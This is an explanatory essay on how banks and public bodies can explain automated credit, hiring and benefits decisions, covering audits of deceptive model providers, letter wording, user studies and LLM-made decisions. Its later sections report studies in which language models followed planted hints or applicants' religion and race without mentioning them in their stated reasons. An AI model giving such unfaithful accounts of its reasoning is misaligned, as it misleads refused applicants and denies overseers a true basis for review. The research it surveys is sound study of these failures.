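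An outside examiner needs access to the network, but a company that knows it is being tested can give false answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts, then deleted the adverts those searches found.

A company may need very few false answers to hide a gap between two groups' approval rates. To bring a gap d down to a permitted level ε, it has to falsify at least (|d| − ε)n answers, where n is the number of test cases from the smaller group. With 200 cases from each group, two false answers can hide a gap of 0.01. If the examiner secretly knows the true answers to 50 of the 400 cases, the chance of catching the company is only about 22%. Godinot and colleagues propose making the company answer a much larger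 set of cases, while cryptography hides which ones the examiner will use. The company would then have to falsify many more answers to be confident of passing, which makes it easier to catch.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested what kind of access helps detect a developer who sometimes reports the output for a different input. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated such a developer. A detector given only yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing, however many queries it had. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection, its average result rose by 0.08 when it was also given the raw score, by another 0.06 with the last hidden layer, and by another 0.05 with the first.

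More queries and computing power helped more in measuring a gap between groups than access to the network's internals did. A regulator could therefore look for discrimination with little inside access if it could trust the answers, but it would need more access to check whether they are trustworthy.

Examiners also shouldn't limit their checks to the reasons a bank reports, because the bank could then avoid scrutiny by leaving a reason out. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that, in language models, making a small share of checks regardless of what the model reports removes the incentive to hide factors. A regulator could likewise test a few features that a bank never mentions in its letters, such as sex or postcode.

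If the network is small enough for a verifier to handle, requiring the bank to prove that the facts it names guarantee the refusal would also expose many disguised models. If changing only a refused applicant's recorded race produces another realistic applicant and reverses the decision, any valid proof must include race among those facts.

A bank with several certified sets could still send the most convenient one, unless the regulator specified the order in which the program tests features.

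## Writing the explanation and testing whether people can use it

A correct result such as "x2 and x3 are sufficient" means nothing to the refused applicant until someone at the bank puts it into plain language. The wording can distort the result, so the bank also needs to test its letters on people.

### From columns to reasons

In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), legal experts judged explanations of credit decisions and found them hard to understand and incomplete. One explanation was a rule with five conditions, beginning "IF checking_account <= 0.16 AND amount <= 0.06". A customer can't tell what 0.16 means because the number is scaled for the computer. The bank should convert such values back into euros, months and dates.

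The bank should also merge columns that describe the same fact before it calculates any scores, since duplicate columns can change which reason ranks first. A credit file might record a missed payment as a number of days late, a count of late accounts and a yes-or-no flag, but the applicant needs to read about it only once.

Merging features under a broad label can make an explanation too vague to check. An applicant can check "a card payment due on 3 March" against a bank statement, but not "payment history".

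US rules discourage lenders from listing more than four reasons, but *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that the same rules also forbid leaving out any principal reason. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) argues that someone who learns only one of three disqualifying reasons may fix it, reapply and be refused again. It recommends naming every reason or at least stating that there are others. A bank whose sufficient set has six facts should therefore not cut it to four without telling the applicant.

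The letter also has to name the comparison group behind any ranking and state whether an employee took part in the decision. It should present correcting a fact and objecting to the decision as separate requests, because the person who fixes a wrong record may have no power to overrule the network.

### Three letters to the refused applicant

Suppose the applicant has been in her job for ten months and a credit bureau has reported a missed card payment. Whichever method the bank uses, its letter can end with the same paragraph:

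> Our automated system made this decision, and no employee reviewed it. The system used your income (€4,200 a month), your time in your current job (ten months) and your payment record (one missed card payment, due on 3 March). If any of these facts is wrong, you can write to our records team, who will check it with the credit bureau. If they are right but you disagree with the decision, you can ask for a credit officer, who can reconsider and change it.

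The opening depends on the method. From the minimal sufficient set, the bank could write:

> We refused your application because you have a missed payment on record and have been in your job for two years or less. We refuse everyone to whom both of these apply, whatever their income.

From the Shapley values:

> The main reason we refused was your missed payment. The second was your short time in your current job. Your income counted slightly in your favour. To rank these reasons, we compared you with a group in which every combination of income, time in job and payment record is equally common.

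From the counterfactuals:

> We would have approved your application if you had been in your job for more than two years or had no missed payments on record. Either change would have been enough by itself, with your other details the same.

| | Sufficient set | Shapley values | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court of Justice's standard | Probably met | Doubtful | Probably met |
| US principal-reasons rule | Met | Met | Met if the bank also calls both facts its reasons |
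| Contesting | She knows which facts to check | She knows which fact to check first | She knows that removing a false missed payment would be enough |
| Planning | She learns the two-year limit, but not whether passing it would help her | She learns no limit and no way to qualify | She learns how long to stay in her job |
| Main omission | What would have led to approval | How the facts combined | That she also has to keep her high income |

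The Shapley letter fits US law well because it ranks the reasons, but it may not satisfy European law because it doesn't show the applicant how the bank used her data. The sentence about her income may also mislead her into asking for a raise, which wouldn't change the decision. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) found the same problem in consumer finance, where standard methods highlighted features that people couldn't change or wouldn't have benefited from changing.

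The sufficient-set letter has a less obvious gap. The applicant might assume that she will qualify once one of the two facts no longer applies. That happens to be true for her, but someone with a low income could get the same letter, stay in their job for two years and be refused again.

The counterfactual letter has to mention the missed payment even if she can't undo it, or she will have no reason to check whether it was hers.

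None of the letters gives her grounds to argue that she would have repaid. For this reason, Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors are of limited value for contesting a decision. She could still object to the rule itself, as someone might object to being refused for living in an area with many defaults, but none of the letters gives the bank's reason for the rule.

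The best letter for her would combine the sufficient set with the counterfactuals and add that she must keep her present income.

### What people read into an explanation

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) tested explanations similar to these on people without technical training. They trained a small neural network on credit data and presented its scores as decisions about raising a credit card limit. In interviews, nine people who had applied for a credit card studied SHAP scores, counterfactuals and curves showing how the score changes with one feature.

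The interviewees mostly understood what each explanation showed, but they drew conclusions that it did not support. Four thought a negative SHAP score showed which way to change the feature. Seven assumed that the facts in a counterfactual had mattered most. A reader of the third letter could make the same mistake and conclude that her time in the job counted for more than the missed payment.

The researchers then measured the problem with 316 people recruited online. Some questions could be answered from the explanation, and for the others the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". People who saw only the SHAP chart and a short note about it got 67.6% of the first kind right but only 28.7% of the second. For the curves, people got 16.4% of the second kind right.

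A chatbot that pointed out when a question went beyond the SHAP chart raised the figure from 28.7% to 49.7%. A version that also supplied the right kind of explanation raised it to 65.7%. Participants also did better on the questions that the chart could answer, so they had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell". They took the test without the chatbot, but only after asking it at least five questions about each of two sample applicants, so a printed warning would probably achieve less.

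The participants were crowd workers paid a flat fee to judge other people's applications. Someone who has been refused a loan she needs might read the explanation more carefully than they did, or might be too upset to.

Plainer wording may not solve the problem. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found that people were especially likely to read too much into the explanations they understood best. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand but were less often misled by them. A bank should therefore check what readers wrongly infer from a letter as well as what they understand.

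### Feeling informed

People can be satisfied with an explanation that gives no reason for the answer. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people to choose the best age for imaginary retirees to start claiming US Social Security. After each of ten practice cases, one group saw only the right answer. A second group also got an empty explanation, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." A third got a real explanation, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments.

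All three groups then took a test without help, with bonuses for accuracy. The average error was 2.87 years for people who had received no explanations, 3.05 for those who had received empty ones and 2.52 for those who had received real ones. Although empty explanations were no better than none, people were as satisfied with the program that gave them as with the one that gave real explanations. Real explanations had a modest benefit. People who received them clearly did better than those who received empty ones, but did significantly better than those who received none only when the researchers compared bonuses instead of errors.

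A bank can, without meaning to, write a letter that sounds helpful but tells the applicant only what they could have guessed, such as "Our system considered your income, employment and payment history together to reach the right decision for you."

Studies of hiring mostly measure what people want or feel. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) had 1,919 US job seekers choose from pairs of imaginary hiring systems. The table shows how much each feature changed the probability that they chose a system.

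| Feature of the hiring system | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A human makes the final decision | +27.2 |
| A human will review a rejection | +15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | +12.9 |
| Applicants get a "meaningful explanation" | +12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | +6.8 |

Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants raised the probability by 28.5 points, about as much as having a human decide. People valued the right to a review no more when the system made more mistakes, so they may value it partly as a matter of respect. But no real job depended on the participants' choices, and they saw only the words "meaningful explanation", never an actual explanation. The results therefore show that people want explanations, but the study did not test whether they can use them.

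*Let's Get You Hired* (2025) reports that job applicants used a system that explained its hiring feedback and rated it 40% fairer than their past experience of applying for jobs. This is weak evidence because people may remember old rejections bitterly, and no comparison group used the same system without explanations.

### Whether explanations help people contest

The interview study *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) reports that participants wanted explanations so that they could find errors in their data and appeal. One American participant said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal."

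But an explanation may not be enough. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that a refused loan applicant would also need to check her data, test whether changes would alter the result, and compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. All three letters help her check her data, and the third also reports two changes that the bank has tested for her, but none of them lets her compare herself with other applicants.

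The paper also surveys 168 legal cases. In all six that concerned online platforms, the algorithm received full scrutiny, but the claimants lost on points of legal doctrine.

None of the experiments described here followed refused applicants to see whether a better letter led to more successful challenges. The case for using explanations to contest decisions therefore still depends on argument and on how people expect to use them.

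### Whether explanations help the people who decide

A loan officer who reviews the network's refusals also sees explanations, and the right to a human review does little for an applicant if the officer just agrees with the network. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people do this by asking 3,800 of them to predict apartment prices with help from a model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula behind them, which used either two features or eight.

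People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. In the first experiment, they also reported 0.25 points more confidence in their model, on a five-point scale, than people given the hidden eight-feature model, but they followed their model's predictions no more closely. When the model greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see a formula corrected it less than people who couldn't. This difference almost disappeared in a later experiment when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, so the formula had probably distracted people from the apartment's features. The first three experiments used crowd workers on a flat fee, so being wrong didn't reduce their pay.

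Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, also used crowd workers but paid them for accuracy, with bonuses they couldn't earn by simply copying the AI. On one task, judging whether beer reviews were positive, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. Together they reached 89% when the AI showed how confident it was, and 88% when it also highlighted the words behind its answer. Explanations added no significant benefit on the other two tasks either, even when a person wrote them. On two of the three tasks, explaining the AI's answer made people more likely to accept it when it was wrong.

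Both experiments made the essential comparison between a prediction with an explanation and a prediction alone. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that a prediction made people more accurate and that adding an explanation had no significant effect. Without the prediction-only group, the researchers would have credited the explanation with the whole improvement.

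Explanations seem to raise professionals' confidence more easily than their accuracy. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) reports a field experiment in six European job centres, where counsellors assessed real people's risk of long-term unemployment. In three of the centres, counsellors also saw the six features that, according to SHAP, had contributed most to the model's assessment. They became relatively more confident when these features matched those they already considered important. With only three centres in each group, local differences could have affected the result, though the researchers consider this highly unlikely.

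In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews, each with either one of eight kinds of Shapley value or no explanation. None of the eight reliably improved accuracy, but three raised the odds of reviewers reporting higher confidence by about 50% to 60%. Several of the researchers work for Feedzai, which sells fraud detection, so they had little commercial reason to look for this result.

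Making an explanation more persuasive doesn't seem to help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of the people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among people given a neutral explanation and lower among those given explanations written to persuade.

Some newer results are more favourable. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that explanations about fairness slightly improved people's parole decisions and made them fairer on several measures, although the researchers couldn't establish why. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, and the gain was larger when the AI gave an explanation. But studies with explanations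 may differ from the others in other ways, and the comparison was with people who had no AI. Crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants, so results from crowd workers may not apply to loan officers.

Where the AI was also tested alone, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two did alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. A bank therefore can't assume that adding a loan officer and an explanation will correct the network's mistakes.

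### A minimum test before sending letters

A bank could test its letter in a few days with 300 people who have recently applied for credit. It would randomly give 100 of them the real letter, 100 a letter of the same length that explains nothing, and 100 only notice of the refusal. With groups of this size, the bank can usually detect a difference of about 20 percentage points. The bank should pay people for correct answers so that they have a reason to read carefully.

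1. **Predicting.** Ask what the bank would decide if the applicant had been in her job for over two years, if she had also lost her high income, and if she had only got a raise. The network's answers are approve, refuse and refuse.
2. **Recognising limits.** Ask whether the bank will still use the same rule next year, and offer "cannot tell from this letter" as an answer.
3. **Finding an error.** Give everyone a page of true facts about the applicant, on which she has never missed a payment. Count how many people notice the conflict with the bank's record and ask the records team to correct it.

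The bank should set the pass mark before the test and should not count satisfaction toward it. If people with the real letter do no better than people with the empty one, the bank should rewrite the letter.

The bank should also test its loan officers on past applications, including some that the network wrongly refused because of errors planted in the record. Half the officers would see only the score, and half would also see the explanation. All should write down their own view first, since Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people shown a formula corrected its mistakes better in an experiment that worked this way. If the officers who see explanations overturn fewer of the wrong refusals, the bank should stop showing explanations until it has a version that helps.

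## Explaining decisions made with large language models

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. A bank could give one the refused applicant's payslips, her employer's letter and credit report, and ask it for a decision with reasons. Employers could do the same with CVs, and insurers with claim files.

A large language model might take the loan applicant's 5,000-word file as input, instead of the loan network's three features. Few of those words mean much alone; "missed" counts against her only next to "payment". The same file can lead to a refusal on one run and an approval on the next. The bank may also rent the model from a provider that keeps the weights secret. But unlike the loan network, the model will generate reasons when prompted.

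The bank's decision is harder to explain when a language model makes it than when the model only writes the letter. Pesch notes in *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models* that an authority could have a separate component decide on building permits and use a language model only to write the text, or let the model's text determine the decision. If the loan network decides and a language model writes the letter, the bank can explain the network as before and check the letter against the result.

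### Tracing the decision to the file

Attribution can show which parts of the file influenced the decision. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) proposes Grad-ELLM, a gradient-based method that scores how strongly each token (a word or part of a word) affected the next token the model generated, then combines the scores over the whole output. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a bank that rents its model usually lacks.

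The model's input also includes the text it has already written. When it produces the word "refuse", it may be relying mostly on a sentence it has just written, such as "The applicant has a recent missed payment". *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence back through such sentences to the original file. Suppose 80% of the score for "refuse" is attributed to that sentence and 10% directly to the credit report. If 90% of the sentence's score is attributed to the report, the report's total is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 82%. On models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, this approach beat ordinary attribution in every faithfulness test, by an average of 11% on two sets of questions and 16% on mathematics problems.

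If the bank doesn't have the model's weights, it can delete one passage at a time and run the model again to see whether the decision changes. If the file has 200 passages and the bank runs each shortened version 20 times to average out random variation, it needs 4,000 runs for one applicant. It may still miss a fact that appears in two passages, because deleting only one of them may not change the decision.

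Shapley values deal with such overlaps by testing combinations of passages. But Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) report in *TracLLM* that existing attribution methods such as Shapley values are slow or perform poorly on long texts. Their program uses a guided search to make these methods faster and more accurate. *TokenShapley* (2025) improved the accuracy of matching individual words to their sources by 11% to 23% on two tests. However, a passage that supports a statement may not be the one that led the model to write it.

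Measuring faithfulness is also difficult. If a test uses the scores to decide which words to keep, a method that gives higher scores on average keeps more of the text, so it can look more faithful without choosing better words. Another problem, described in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), is that a model can write plausible text from what it learned in training even after someone deletes the important sentences. A model that assesses CVs might write "limited leadership experience" whatever the CV contains.

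The applicant could still use a pointer such as "this decision relied on page 3 of your credit report", because she can check that page for errors. She couldn't learn from it what would have changed the result.

### The model's own account

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may leave out something that changed the answer. In 2023, Turpin and co-authors added cues to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues influenced the models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention them.

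In 2025, Chen and co-authors at Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, including a user's opinion and an answer key in the question's metadata, and checked whether the models acknowledged the hint when it changed their answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young then tested 12 models with public weights and found acknowledgment rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

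A keyword count in the same study found acknowledgements of the hints in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their final answers. Final answers may omit the hints partly because they are shorter. But an applicant would normally receive only the final answer, so she would miss the more complete account.

*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Anthropic had written that its recent models no longer regularly showed the behaviour these tests rely on, but all thirty models still sometimes followed wrong hints. The GPT-5.6 models were among the most likely to follow them and rarely mentioned the hints. Models generally acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones.

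The exact rates are uncertain because the newest models show only a summary of their reasoning, which may itself leave out the hint, and because the result depends on which model judges the transcripts. A recent judge model rated DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as far more faithful than the 2025 study had, while an older judge came close to the published figure.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because the text may set out steps that really led to the answer but leave out what prompted them. This defence is reasonable for an engineer who wants to follow the steps, but less helpful to a refused applicant. US lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit, and an unmentioned fact that reversed the decision would probably be one of them.

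Facts about applicants can have the same effect as hints. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, university admissions and 2,500 artificial loan applications. They looked for facts that changed decisions but that the models cited as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed. The table shows their results for loans.

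| Version of the application that did better | Models affected | Increase in approvals, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Female applicant | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Proficient English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Formal tone | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Minority race or ethnicity | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |

Claude Sonnet 4 received two applications that differed only in a sentence about religion. It refused one, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying that creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Either explanation would look sensible in a letter to the applicant. The model mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the responses where changing such a sentence reversed the decision.

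*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found that models favoured female and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones.

People also leave influences out of their explanations. *Judge AI* (2026) compares how human judges and GPT explained their rulings in an experiment that varied how sympathetic the defendant was. None of the groups mentioned sympathy in their written reasons.

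### Changing one fact and asking again

Arcuschin and colleagues needed only the models' outputs, so a bank can run this kind of test on a rented model:

1. Use the same model version, prompt and settings as for the real decision.
2. Make a copy of the file with one fact changed everywhere it appears.
3. Run both versions many times and compare how often the model refuses.
4. Check whether the stated reasons mention the fact.

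Suppose the model refuses the applicant's real file in 90 of 100 runs, but refuses a version that lists three years in her job in only 30 of 100. The difference is 60 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 11 points. The bank can truthfully say that her short time in the job made a refusal much more likely.

The test also shows that the model would have approved her real file one time in ten. Pesch warns that inconsistent outputs could breach a public authority's duty to treat similar cases alike. A bank should therefore decide in advance how to handle such outputs, for example by taking the majority result from a fixed number of runs.

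Small effects are hard to detect in a single file. If the model refuses about half the time, the bank needs roughly 2,500 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference. It is more efficient to test many files, running each version once. Suppose that changing the name on 2,500 applications from male to female turns 220 refusals into approvals and 130 approvals into refusals. Approvals rise by 90, or 3.6 percentage points. McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues used, considers only the files where the decision changed:

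(220 − 130)² / (220 + 130) = 23.1.

If the name had no effect, chance would produce a result this large less than once in 100,000 tests. But 130 decisions changed in the opposite direction, so a reversal after running one applicant's file once is weak evidence about that applicant.

The two versions must not differ in any other way. If the bank changes her start date but leaves an old payslip in the file, the contradiction may affect the model's decision. Arcuschin and colleagues used a quality check to catch such problems, and it removed 42% of the facts they had planned to test. The method also finds only influences that someone thinks to look for, although the researchers used another language model to suggest candidates. When they planted hidden biases in a model, the test found 85% of them.

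The bank should compare the wording of its explanations across groups, as well as the decisions. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may write shorter, more negative or less specific explanations for minority groups. Two rejected applicants could each receive a letter, but only one might learn enough from it to challenge the decision.

### Looking inside the model

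Researchers with access to the weights can study how the model produced a particular output. Circuit tracing divides the model's internal activity into parts that respond to recognisable things, such as mentions of debt, and maps how those parts affected one another and the answer. Researchers can then suppress a part to see whether the answer changes. Other researchers try to label individual neurons by their main function. In the applicant's case, either approach might show that activity related to unpaid debts pushed the model towards "refuse".

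A model's internal activity can reveal differences between groups that its decisions do not. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identified a pattern of activity associated with expertise, and found that strengthening or weakening it changed how often models hired candidates. Hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups, but the internal signals that influenced hiring did. An auditor could treat this as a warning that the model might discriminate in other cases. The difference would explain a particular rejection only if it had affected that decision.

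These methods are far from producing a notice for an applicant. When Anthropic introduced its circuit-tracing method in 2025, a person needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of only tens of words. Even if software now does much of that work, someone has to translate the model's internal activity into facts about the applicant. A part of the model labelled "financial trouble" might respond to a missed payment, a low balance or both. To find out which mattered, the bank would have to change each fact in the file and rerun the model, a test that does not require examining the model's internal activity.

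### Whether model-written reasons satisfy the law

Suppose the model writes a letter citing the missed payment and the newer job. Whether those count as the reasons for the decision depends partly on who made it. Pesch argues that if no person was meaningfully involved, such a letter cannot satisfy a European public authority's duty to give reasons, because it does not reveal what determined the output. But if an official checks the letter and adopts its reasons, even without changing anything, they become the official's own. A court can then assess the reasons without knowing how the model produced them.

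The law firm Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025) is also optimistic, arguing that most decisions made with generative AI can already be explained as well as we expect human decisions to be.

Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, argues that the decision-maker has to do the reasoning. Nevada planned to have a Google system draft rulings on unemployment benefits for human referees to check and sign, cutting the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. Pasquale contrasts this with the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*, where judges held that a minister had to consider people's submissions himself rather than rely on a summary. Pasquale and Malgieri, in *Generative AI, Explainability, and Experiments in Benefits Administration*, see a good case for excluding language models' outputs from administrative and judicial decisions entirely.

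Pesch's distinction is sound in principle, but a referee can hardly assess a hearing transcript and a draft ruling in five minutes. Pesch also acknowledges that reviewers will be tempted to approve drafts without proper scrutiny and that it will be hard to tell afterwards whether they did. A public body that relies on this argument should therefore record what the reviewer read and how often reviewers reject the model's drafts.

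US administrative law may demand more. On Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Ping argues that a model's explanation must match the reasoning it actually followed, because agencies generally cannot defend a decision with reasons they came up with later. Ascher and Lewis argue on the same blog that an agency using a language model to make regulations must explain how it chose and prompted the model and why it considers the results reliable.

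In May 2026, a US court held the government responsible for reasons that a language model wrote. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes how staff of the Department of Government Efficiency asked ChatGPT whether research and arts grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion, then adopted its answers as grounds for cancelling more than 1,400 grants. The government argued that the answers had only provided context, but the court treated them as the government's own and found the cancellations unconstitutional. An organisation that adopts a model's reasons may have to answer for them in court, but the ruling does not establish that such reasons adequately explain a decision.

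Having a loan officer adopt the model's reasons solves less of the problem for a private bank. If the officer would have approved the applicant had the model not recommended refusal, the US duty to give accurate reasons probably also covers whatever led the model to that recommendation. In the EU, the Consumer Credit Directive still entitles the applicant to an explanation of the automated processing.

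Regulators' guidance mostly concerns AI explanations in general. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) summarises a paper from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which considers explanations especially important for claims decisions. The association suggests that insurers could use simpler models, or add safeguards such as human oversight when they cannot explain a complex model well enough. Safeguards may reduce mistakes, but a claimant still does not learn from them why the insurer refused to pay. The Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance on explaining automated decisions and invited comments until 26 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026).

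A bank can avoid much of this uncertainty by using the language model only to extract facts from the applicant's file, such as her income, start date and missed payments, and then applying a readable rule to those facts. The bank would lose any useful information that the chosen fields leave out. If a language model also writes the letter, the bank still has to check it, because *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* found that explanations could fail to show people how to qualify even when the decision rules were fully readable.
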